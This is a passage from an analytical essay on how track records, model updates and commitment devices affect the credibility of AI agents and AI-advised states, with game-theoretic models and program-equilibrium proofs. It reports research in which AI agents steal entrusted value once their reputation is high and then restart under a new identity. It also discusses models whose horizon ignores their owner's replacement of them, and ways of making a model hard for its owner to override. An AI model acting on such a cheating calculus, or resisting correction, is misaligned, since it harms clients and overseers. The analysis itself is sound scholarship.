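Rivals also need to know what would count as a failure. Itoh recounts Kreps's view that no contract can foresee every contingency, so employees need shared principles to judge whether an employer has acted fairly. Kreps called these principles, and the ways a firm communicates them, corporate culture. A declared military doctrine could serve the same purpose. If a rival seizes an uninhabited island and the model recommends only sanctions, observers need a standard for judging whether that counts as yielding. Without one, each new model may apply the owner's policy differently, and the incidents won't form a consistent record.

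### Cheap names

An owner can also escape its record by replacing its name. If a new name costs nothing and customers trust newcomers, Kreps's seller can cheat every round, earn 2 each time, and return under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in the 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

Suppose a seller that cheats pays *A* for a new name in the next round, and values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. Cheating once gains 1 immediately and costs δ × *A*. Honesty is at least as good if *A* is 1/δ or more, which is about 1.1 when δ is 0.9. The cost could be an entry fee, or the income lost while customers give newcomers little business. Giving newcomers little business also penalises honest ones, because customers can't tell them from returning cheats.

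### When an AI agent should cheat and start again

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this choice for AI agents that sell services. It describes an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the agent's average score, and the maturity measures how much evidence, weighted towards recent rounds, supports that score. Together they determine the agent's activity, which is how much business customers give it. In the paper's numerical examples, activity is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

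In each round the agent can operate honestly, earning a fee on its activity and choosing how much to spend on quality, which raises its later scores. It can instead deviate by taking a large share of the value customers have entrusted to it. After deviating, it pays a fixed cost to get back into business and restarts with almost no record.

The market may also require the agent to post a stake, a deposit proportional to its activity that it forfeits if it cheats. The stake makes cheating less profitable, but it ties up money even while the agent is honest.

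The condition for honesty is simplest when a single round barely changes the record. Let *v* be activity, *f* the fee rate, θ the share that the agent can take, *s* the stake as a share of activity, *a* the cost per round of tying up each unit of stake, *K* the cost of re-entry and *V*₀ the value of a fresh identity. The agent stays honest if

(*f* − *a* × *s*) × *v* / (1 − δ) ≥ (θ − *s*) × *v* − *K* + δ × *V*₀

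The left side is the value of earning fees indefinitely. The right side is the proceeds of cheating once, minus the cost of re-entry, plus what the agent can earn under its new identity.

In the baseline case of Gatta and colleagues, the fee is 6%, a cheating agent takes 70%, re-entry costs 0.05, and a new identity starts with a level and maturity of 0.01. With no stake and a δ of 0.9, the value they use for slowly changing records, honesty is worth 0.6*v* and cheating is worth about 0.7*v* − 0.045, where *v* is the agent's activity. The agent therefore cheats once its activity exceeds 0.446. It stays honest when its level and maturity are both 0.4, but cheats when they are both 0.5. Here a better reputation makes the agent less trustworthy, because each extra unit of activity adds more to what it can steal now than to the value of its future fees.

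With a 10% stake, cheating no longer pays. If tying up the money costs 3% of the stake per round, honesty is worth 0.57*v* and cheating about 0.6*v* − 0.045, so cheating would pay only at an activity above about 1.5, and the maximum is 1. A stake of just under 8% is enough to deter cheating. An agent that considered only the current round would need a stake of about 61%, so most of the deterrence comes from the prospect of future business. Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model numerically for slowly changing records. They find that larger stakes shrink the range of records at which cheating pays, and eventually eliminate it. The simple formula becomes less accurate as records change faster.

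A larger stake never leads an honest agent to invest more in quality and may lead it to invest less, because an agent with more money tied up gains less from extra business. If the money could earn very high returns elsewhere, a larger stake can even make a busy agent more tempted to cheat. Under the paper's assumptions, however, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat when records change slowly.

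Under the same formula, the incentive to be honest depends on whether δ reflects the model's future or the owner's. With δ at 0.95 and no stake, the agent is honest at every level of activity. If there is a 5% chance per round that the owner replaces the model, and the model cares about nothing that happens afterwards, its effective δ falls to about 0.90 and it cheats once its activity exceeds roughly 0.53. The owner keeps earning fees after the replacement, so its δ is still 0.95 and it would want all its models to stay honest. A stake wouldn't necessarily make the model honest, because the money belongs to the owner and the model may not care about losing it.

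### Registries and evidence that expires

Markets for AI agents are starting to need rules about what a record describes. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, provides three public registries. As Gatta and colleagues describe them, the identity registry gives each agent a token linked to a description of its abilities and the blockchain address that controls it, the reputation registry holds clients' feedback on that identity, and the validation registry holds proofs and third-party attestations. The standard doesn't prescribe how to combine feedback into a score. It also doesn't tie the token to a verified person or company, so a controller can abandon one identity and register another. Owners can also transfer tokens of this kind, which would make an agent's record a tradeable name in almost exactly Tadelis's sense.

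A stable identity can hide a change of model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that agents publish their estimated reliability together with the evidence for it, the version of the underlying model and an expiry date. An agent might claim 91% reliability on a named benchmark, for version 3.2, valid for thirty days. If the provider changes the model, the earlier evidence expires and the agent has to prove its reliability again. Clients can test the agent on tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on an independent evaluator's signed results.

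Mittal argues that reliable agents can distinguish themselves only if agents that keep up a false claim lose more than they gain, and that agents must keep the same identity long enough for a bad record to hurt them. The proposal is a design with a simulation on invented figures, and it depends on somebody noticing when an agent's version changes, which can be hard from outside.

Other proposals discount old evidence less. In *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), each agent has separate records for different kinds of work. Recent and rigorously checked results count for more, but there is no special rule for a new version. In the paper's example, an agent with only 30 expert-checked security audits is a better choice for a new audit than one that has completed 500 debugging tasks. Similar caution would apply to using a model's record of firmness in tariff disputes to predict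 how it will respond to a military threat. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) doubt that central registries of past performance will scale. They prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for work and clients check the agents' skills through digital certificates.

The choice of what to attach a record to determines what an update destroys:

| Record attached to | What happens at an update | Main weakness |
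| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Earlier evidence expires | The successor has to build a record from nothing |
| Registry identity | Scores carry over | The controller can change the model or abandon the identity |
| Owner | The record carries over | It may describe models quite unlike the current one |

For commercial agents, it is often better to discard the track record when the model is updated, because a client can run a hundred test tasks on the new version in an afternoon. Resolve is much harder to re-test. Resisting in a staged crisis doesn't bring the losses it would in a real one, and real crises are so rare that a state would hardly ever have a record if its evidence expired with each version. Rivals will probably have to rely on the owner's record, even though it is less informative about the current model.

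### From services to threats

Unlike the cheating agent, a state can't start again under a new name, because its territory, alliances and enemies stay the same. This doesn't necessarily make its reputation more binding. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart under a new identity after cheating with one that keeps its old identity and maturity but has a lower score. They prove that, with the value of future business held fixed, cheating is at least as attractive to the second agent, provided that its damaged record is still better than a newcomer's. Similarly, a state with a long record of standing firm might survive one concession rather well if rivals average over its history. But if they reason like the challengers in Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession reveals the state's type, and its long history doesn't help.

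The finding that temptation can grow with reputation doesn't apply directly to the deterrence game, where yielding saves the defender 1 whatever its reputation. It fits bluffing better, because a government with a strong reputation can make threats over issues it wouldn't fight for, and it gains more from each bluff the more others believe it.

In Kreps's account, the seller and its customers both benefit when the seller honours its name, so both want the arrangement to last. A challenger wants deterrence to fail, so it has good reason to argue that a new model isn't bound by the old one's record, and to test whether that is true. An equilibrium that rests mainly on shared expectations is therefore likely to be more fragile for threats than for services.

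Shareholders can profit from a company's good name by selling the company, but a departing government can't sell the state's reputation to its successor. It may still protect that reputation for the sake of its party, its legacy or the country. If it doesn't care about these, it has a last-round problem of its own, and choosing a resolute model won't help if the government can override it.

### Blaming the old model

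A state that can't change its name can still blame the model and replace it. Whether rivals should accept that explanation depends on the state's record of choosing models.

Suppose 5% of owners take care to install resolute models and succeed nine times in ten. Other owners end up with a resolute model one time in twenty. Each model faces one test, which reveals whether it is resolute, and the owner then replaces it. Bayes' rule gives the credibility of the next model:

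| Owner's earlier models | Credibility of the next model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.09 |
| One resisted | 0.46 |
| Two resisted | 0.85 |
| Two resisted, then one yielded | 0.60 |
| Two resisted, then two yielded | 0.19 |
| One yielded | 0.05 |

With the payoffs used so far, challengers stay out when credibility is above one half. An owner whose first two models resisted can therefore lose one crisis, perhaps to an unusually bold challenger, replace the model and still deter the next challenger. This works only once, and only for an owner with a good record. Different starting figures would change the numbers, but an established owner could still withstand a failure better than a new one.

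The calculation assumes the concession was an accident, but a government could instruct its model to yield, avoid a fight, and then announce that the model was defective. If replacing the model fully restored the government's credibility, the government would lose 1 by resisting and only the replacement cost by yielding. It would then resist only if a replacement cost more than 1, and installing another model usually costs much less than fighting. Rivals who understand this should discount the excuse, especially when the concession suited the government.

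An owner that blames a concession on its model also weakens its own claim to earlier successes. If the concession reflected only that model's disposition, the resistance of earlier models may have reflected only theirs, and rivals have less reason to expect the next model to resist. Survey experiments could test whether foreign observers attribute conduct to states or to whoever decides for them.

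## Commitment devices and the owner's power to change the model

An owner whose record is short, or comes from models quite unlike its current one, can still make a threat believable with a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents the owner from backing down or leaves it worse off if it does. The device changes the defender's options in the current crisis, so in principle it does not depend on a track record. The difficulty with an AI model is that the owner usually keeps the power to dismantle the device.

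### Giving up the choice

An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who knows this doesn't need to consider whether the army wants to. Schelling applied the idea to nuclear deterrence, where carrying out a threat could be suicidal. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on commitment devices, Reiter (2025) quotes Schelling's advice to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter discusses five devices that Schelling described: running a risk of accidental war, signing alliance treaties, stationing small forces abroad whose deaths would draw in the rest of the army, appearing mad, and handing the decision to a machine.

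In the deterrence game, a defender that removes its option to yield has a credibility of 1, so nobody challenges it. The defender gets its best payoff by giving up the option it would have chosen if challenged.

Removing the option altogether is drastic when resisting means nuclear war. Schelling's alternative was the threat that leaves something to chance. A government may not convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, but it can take steps that might start one by accident, such as moving its forces close to the enemy's. Suppose the challenger would lose *D* times as much in a war as it hopes to gain, and a challenge leads to war with probability *q*. Challenging is then worthwhile only if *q* is below 1/(1 + *D*). With the payoffs used so far, *D* is 1, so the risk has to exceed one half to deter a challenge. If *D* is 99, any risk above 1% is enough.

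This works only if the defender can't remove the risk after the challenge, when it would badly want to. A model authorized to act within seconds could create such a risk even if its owner had an off switch, as long as the switch sometimes worked too late. Reiter argues that no state since 1945 has deliberately created a risk of accidental war to gain leverage, and that fear of such a war has almost never produced a concession.

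### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can back up a threat. Leaders can tie their own hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, typically anger from voters or colleagues at home, which political scientists call audience costs. They can also sink costs by spending resources at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

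In the deterrence game with a penalty of *a* for yielding, a challenged defender gets −*a* if it yields and −1 if it resists, so it resists if *a* is greater than 1. If nobody challenges, the defender doesn't incur the penalty. Sunk costs don't affect the later choice, because the money is spent whether the defender yields or resists. They can deter a challenger only as evidence of what kind of defender would spend so much. An ordinary defender that expects a challenge gains 1 by deterring it, so it would pay up to 1 to pass for a resolute one. Suppose a resolute defender cares more about the issue, and gets 3 if the challenger stays out, 1 if it resists a challenge and 0 if it yields. It gains 2 by deterring a challenge instead of fighting, so a payment between 1 and 2 identifies it as resolute.

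Fearon finds that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Heavy spending remains informative after a model update because it is evidence about the owner. A penalty for backing down also survives the update if it falls on the owner, as audience costs do. But a disposition to resist that exists only in one model's weights disappears when the owner replaces those weights.

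### The model as a delegate

An owner can also hand the decision to someone who would rather resist. Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, borrows an example from economics of a manager whose job is to keep the company in the market regardless of profits. This manager would fight a new competitor where the owner would make room. In the deterrence game, even a small bonus for resisting would be enough to make the manager resist, because the owner bears the losses. A challenger who knows about the bonus stays out, so the owner never has to pay it.

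Delegation can support cooperation as well as threats. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if two owners each act through an agent and everyone can see the contracts, suitable contracts can sustain any efficient outcome that both owners prefer to an equilibrium of the game they would otherwise play themselves.

Private contracts achieve much less. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) found that in the basic case they support only outcomes that were already Nash equilibria without agents, though there are exceptions. The deterrence game has an equilibrium in which the challenger expects resistance and stays out, so the owner loses nothing by employing a resolute agent. But this equilibrium is fragile. If there is even a 1% chance that somebody will challenge by mistake, the owner does slightly better by secretly telling the agent to yield, and a challenger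 who realises this will challenge.

A public contract also fails if the parties can renegotiate it. Suppose the manager gets a bonus of 0.5 for resisting a challenge, and resisting would cost the owner 1.5, including the bonus. If the owner pays the manager 0.5 to yield, the manager is no worse off and the owner saves 1. A larger bonus doesn't help, because yielding still saves 1, which the two can share. A challenger who expects them to renegotiate will ignore the contract.

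A human manager can refuse new terms, but the owner of an AI model can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or disregard its advice without its agreement. Training might make a model more disposed to resist than most managers are, but further training can remove that disposition. Leskelä, drawing on work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, notes that an owner gains credibility from a delegate only if binding the delegate is already credible.

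### The price of an override

Let *k* be the owner's loss from overriding or updating a model that is set to resist. After a challenge, the owner's payoff is −1 if it leaves the model alone and −*k* if it overrides it to yield, so it leaves the model alone only if *k* is greater than 1. If challengers are unsure of *k*, the credibility of the threat is the probability they assign to *k* being greater than 1. The model's own resolve does not affect this calculation, so even a perfectly resolute model deters nobody if challengers know that *k* is less than 1.

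Owners usually have several ways to make a model back down, and *k* is the cost of the cheapest one. If changing supplier would cost 4, retraining would cost 2, and rewriting the model's standing instructions would cost 0.1, then *k* is 0.1.

Routine updates push *k* towards zero. The owner already has the staff and procedures for changing the model, and if a new version is due next week, making it more accommodating adds almost no work or expense. Routine updates also reduce the political damage, because an owner that installs a scheduled version can claim it was fixing security flaws, whereas overruling the model in the middle of a crisis is visibly backing down.

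The cost of changing course can also rise as a crisis goes on. In Caruana and Einav's (2008) *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, players can revise their plans as often as they like before a deadline, but each change has a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. A plan becomes binding once changing it would cost a player more than the change would gain. For two players with two actions each, Caruana and Einav find a single equilibrium, which doesn't depend on who moves first. In their entry-deterrence example, higher switching costs don't always bring more commitment power.

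An update could remove the owner's commitment and lead a challenger to act, as a simplified crisis shows. Suppose the owner's loss from overriding its model starts at zero and rises by 0.1 a day, as its forces take up positions that depend on the model's plan. The challenger's loss from calling off its operation also starts at zero and rises by one fifteenth a day. The owner is bound after day 10, when the challenger would lose about 0.67 by withdrawing and 1 by meeting resistance. The challenger foresees that it would withdraw, so it never starts. But suppose a scheduled update on day 8 returns the owner's loss to zero. The owner would then not be bound again until after day 18. The challenger is bound after day 15, while the owner still prefers to give way, so the challenger goes ahead.

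### The Soviet Perimeter system

Writers on automated threats often cite Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if an American nuclear strike killed its leaders. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), someone in the defence ministry had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and, if it found any, tried to contact the ministry. If the ministry answered, the system shut itself off; otherwise, the ability to launch passed to a junior official in a bunker.

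*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes command rockets that would fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes and transmit the launch order to the missiles below. In a November 1984 test, one of them relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team only carried out mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. But a month before Blair's article appeared, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told an interviewer that he had designed a fully automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, that was never built. Surikov recalled that two senior officials approved the design before Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on a general's advice (interview summary in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

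Later accounts support the view that the decision was left to humans. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has given a computer the power to start a war. According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. The present system is harder to judge because its capabilities are officially unknown.

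The Soviet Perimeter system largely avoided the problem of being easy to override, because launch authority passed to the bunker only when the leaders who might revoke it were dead or out of contact. Resolve was still a problem, because the officer on duty would have had nobody left to deter and nothing to gain by launching, like the defender in the last round of the chain store game. The threat therefore still depended on that officer's training and temperament.

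The Soviet government also kept the system secret. Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who had visited the bunkers, called this "utter stupidity", since the system could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Thompson offers several reasons for the secrecy, including the fear that the United States would find a way to disable or trick the system. He thinks the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After a radar warning, they might have had ten minutes to decide whether to launch. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait to find out whether the radar had detected missiles or geese.

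A government could instead try to use automation offensively. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening an automatic nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Russia's leaders would be alive and might be able to call off the strike, so the threat would depend on *k* as usual. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is very unlikely to share the code, for fear of exposing a weakness. They add that it has a strong incentive to bluff if automation brings an advantage, as their survey experiments suggest it can.

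### Making updates harder

An owner could freeze a version of the model and promise that it will decide in every crisis for the next ten years. Challengers would then face a defender whose type stays the same, as in the models of a lasting reputation. The owner could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. In a comment on Leskelä's essay, a reader similarly suggests that an agent could use a blockchain to commit itself to a particular neural network.

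A matching fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the model in it controls the weapons. Freezing the weights preserves the model's old disposition, but it doesn't necessarily raise *k*, because the owner can still rewrite the instructions or overrule the model.

Sharing control over updates raises *k* more directly. The owner could give a veto to an ally that the threat protects, since the ally would have most to lose from a softer model. If the owner would always ask for a change once challenged, and had no other way to override the model, the threat's credibility would equal the probability that the ally refuses, so the threat would deter if the ally was more likely than not to refuse. But the ally might also block a repair that the owner needed. The model's developer seems a less suitable veto holder, because the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic suggests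 that a government may not tolerate a supplier with that much influence.

A public pledge can outlast any version of the model because it concerns the owner's conduct. A government might announce that it will answer a blockade of an island with a blockade of its own, whichever model is advising it. Breaking the pledge does as much political damage after an update as before, and the owner can still correct the model. This is probably the most practical choice for many owners, but it works only if the political damage from breaking the pledge is greater than 1. Governments often word their promises to keep that damage low. Reiter finds that all alliances formed since 1945 contain flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without violating the treaty.

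### Credibility against the power to correct errors

Binding a model also binds the owner to the model's mistakes. Suppose that without a commitment the owner always faces a challenge and yields, for a payoff of 0. With a binding commitment, the owner deters every challenger and gets 1, except that with probability *e* the model retaliates against an attack that never happened and the owner gets −*L*. The commitment is worthwhile only if *e* is below 1/(1 + *L*). For a pricing agent whose needless price war would cost five times what deterrence gains, the error rate must be below about 17% per crisis. If the mistake is a nuclear war and the loss is a million times the gain from deterrence, the rate must be below about one in a million.

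The owner can keep the power to override the model but make using it costly. Suppose the override cost *k* is more than 1, which is what the owner saves by backing down in a real challenge, and less than *L*, the loss from a disastrous mistake. The owner will then override the model to prevent the mistake but not to back down. If *k* is 2 and *L* is 50, the owner would accept a loss of 2 to avoid losing 50, but not to save 1. This works only if the owner discovers the mistake in time, and errors that do less than *k* in damage would go uncorrected.

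The loss from resisting also varies between real fights. Suppose it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4, and the owner learns it only after the challenge. The owner will override the model whenever the loss is greater than *k*. A *k* just above 2 makes resistance slightly more likely than not, so it deters, while letting the owner avoid almost half of the fights, including all those with the largest losses. A challenger who can tell in advance which fights would bring large losses would start those.

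Reiter argues that governments reason in much this way. They fear that tying their hands will drag them into what he calls the wrong war, so they prefer sinking costs. They rarely tie their hands, and when they do, they tie them only as tightly as the threat requires. If he is right, few governments would freeze a military model completely, and rivals should doubt any government that claims it has.

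Freezing a model would sacrifice the safety benefits of frequent updates. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls for periodic independent reviews of nuclear systems to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. It also warns that AI may undermine the assumption that engineers can test such systems adequately. If so, some faults will appear only after deployment, and a review would be of little use if the owner had promised not to act on it.

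### Leskelä's taxonomy of commitments between AI systems

More advanced AI systems might be able to commit themselves in ways that people can't. Leskelä surveys how they might do so in a future where several powerful systems bargain with no authority above them. On Leskelä's account, a system can commit to the extent that it can accurately show others what it intends to do. Leskelä assesses each approach by how many kinds of promise it can handle, how much it depends on a particular design, and whether it requires too many resources.

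| Approach | How it could make a commitment believable | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent design | Systems examine each other's code or reasoning | Systems built with current methods may be as opaque as brains |
| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system, built jointly, judges whether promises are sincere | Running it may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Networks of trust | Systems vouch for others whose design or history they know | The links depend on chance similarities |
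| Automatic mechanism | A simple device responds to events in a fixed way | It can't express complex promises or adapt to surprises |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for its principal | The agent may be as hard to read as the principal |
| Repetition and punishment | Breaking a promise leads to later losses | Honesty at low stakes is weak evidence about high stakes |

Leskelä expects threats to be harder to commit to than cooperation. Many of these approaches need the other side's help, for example in building an arbitrator or inspecting a design. A trading partner has a reason to help, but the target of a threat can refuse and remain unconvinced. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because the target can easily understand them. They are also poor at detecting false alarms, so the most believable threats may also be the most likely to be carried out by mistake.

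### Racing to commit

If binding commitments become easy, each side may want to make one before the other does. In the game of chicken, two drivers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, extends this to any agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Reputation normally restrains them, since giving in to a bully invites more bullying, but Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough.

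In the deterrence game, the first side to visibly lock in its choice (resistance for the defender, attack for the challenger) gets 1, because the other side then gives way. If both lock in before learning of the other's commitment, each gets −1. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but use different theories of fair bargaining to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying. Neither can back down, and they end up in all-out war.

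One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking it through. Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats. He answers that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, that others would find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

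A later reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), originally argued that a superintelligent system could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, weaker claim is that the proposed solution could keep a conflict from escalating into disaster if the two sides' commitments are only slightly incompatible.

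Updates could make these races better or worse. A model gains little by committing first if others expect its owner to replace it next month, and the owner has a chance to undo a reckless commitment before anyone tests it. But updates also weaken the restraint that comes from reputation. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also raises the possibility that AI systems could deploy other agents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit, or lock their successors into incompatible demands. If the owner could not control those agents, updating the original model would no longer cancel the commitment.

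## Reading the other side's policy instead of its record

A record is only indirect evidence of what a decision-maker will do next. If the decision-maker is a computer program, a rival might be able to read the program instead. Economists have known since the 1980s that reading each other's programs changes which outcomes rational players can reach. Most of the theory concerns cooperation between programs a few lines long, so we need to adapt it somewhat before applying it to threats or to large AI models.

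### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect if they meet only once, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit computer programs that choose for them. One example is a pair of programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text file that another program can read. Suppose both players submit this one:

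*If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need a shared history or any prospect of meeting again.

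Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while being punished.

### A one-character update

Now suppose one developer adds a comment to its program, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects, so both payoffs fall from 3 to 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives this example and adds that two programs with the same logic would also defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python.

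Even brief retraining changes many of an AI model's weights, so two rivals whose models cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have to install every update at the same moment. They could instead agree on a list of acceptable program texts, but then each side would need the other's consent before fixing a security flaw. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats the exact-copy program as a special case of cooperating with similar programs. A looser test of similarity would tolerate a small patch, even though such a patch can reverse what a program does.

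### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one such program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

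Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps:

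1. The second FairBot's code shows that if *A* is provable, then *B* is true. The first FairBot's code shows that if *B* is provable, then *A* is true.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are both true.
3. The proof system can itself carry out steps 1 and 2. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
4. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

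Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code doesn't match. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, provided those proof systems have enough in common.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch gives FairBot a limit of *k* characters per proof and proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried to guess this outcome and all were wrong at first. The result also covers pairs of programs with different designs, if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate and allows a long enough search. The search limit has to grow with the length of the other program, so an update that makes a program much longer could leave the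 existing limit too small to find the proof.

A program's default action matters more than one might expect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When the two meet, FairBot defects and the mirror image, which sounds more trusting, cooperates. This follows because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

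If two owners ran FairBot and one updated to the apparently friendlier version, that owner's payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Making the same word swap in the proof shows that two mirror images defect against each other, given long enough searches. Duclaux and colleagues wrote these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with programs that would retaliate and exploits those that wouldn't. This is close to deterrence, but it doesn't require anyone to have seen retaliation.

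### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

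When two such programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 program runs on average and has about a 0.6% chance of continuing beyond 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each program cooperates unconditionally only 5% of the time.

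Against a program that always defects, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. The defector gets 4 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is at most two thirds, this is no better than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, though here the previous rounds happen only in simulation.

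The method gets harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two more on average when ε is small, and the process may never end. If a program instead simulates one player chosen at random, the result may not reveal whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which the second and third players can each gain 5 by defecting, while everyone else loses 3, and the first player can punish one of them by transferring 3 to the other. If the first player simulates only the second and sees it defect, it can't tell whether the second player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third. An alliance facing a common rival could have the same problem.

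They solve this by settling the depth of the simulation in advance, using a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of its first entries removed, which guarantees that it stops sooner. Saving results that come up repeatedly keeps the average running time finite.

These programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than it could secure under punishment, provided they share random numbers. If they don't, a simulated player may cooperate when the real one defects, or the reverse, so a player who defects only some of the time can often escape punishment. Cooper and colleagues prove that in this case no simulation-based program can sustain every outcome that exact copies can.

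### Which updates each program survives

| Program | Updates it survives | Updates that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | None, unless both sides install the same one | Any change to the text |
| Proof search | A rewrite, another programming language or a compatible proof system | One that makes the proof too long or the code too obscure |
| Simulation | Any change that leaves the program's actions the same | One that lets the program recognise a simulation or prevents it from stopping |

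An owner can even switch between proof-based and simulating programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds cooperate with each other. PrudentBot needs one adjustment, because the simulating program cooperates with probability ε even with a program that always defects. If PrudentBot requires its opponent to retaliate against that program with at least 99% probability, ε can be at most 0.01. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

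If an update makes the successor defect, a program that uses proof or simulation will detect this and defect too. A rival that can read the successor's policy therefore doesn't have to estimate how much of it carried over from the previous version, as it would if it relied on that version's record. Frequent updates then don't damage credibility, as long as the rival can read each version before the next crisis.

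### Promises that depend on other promises

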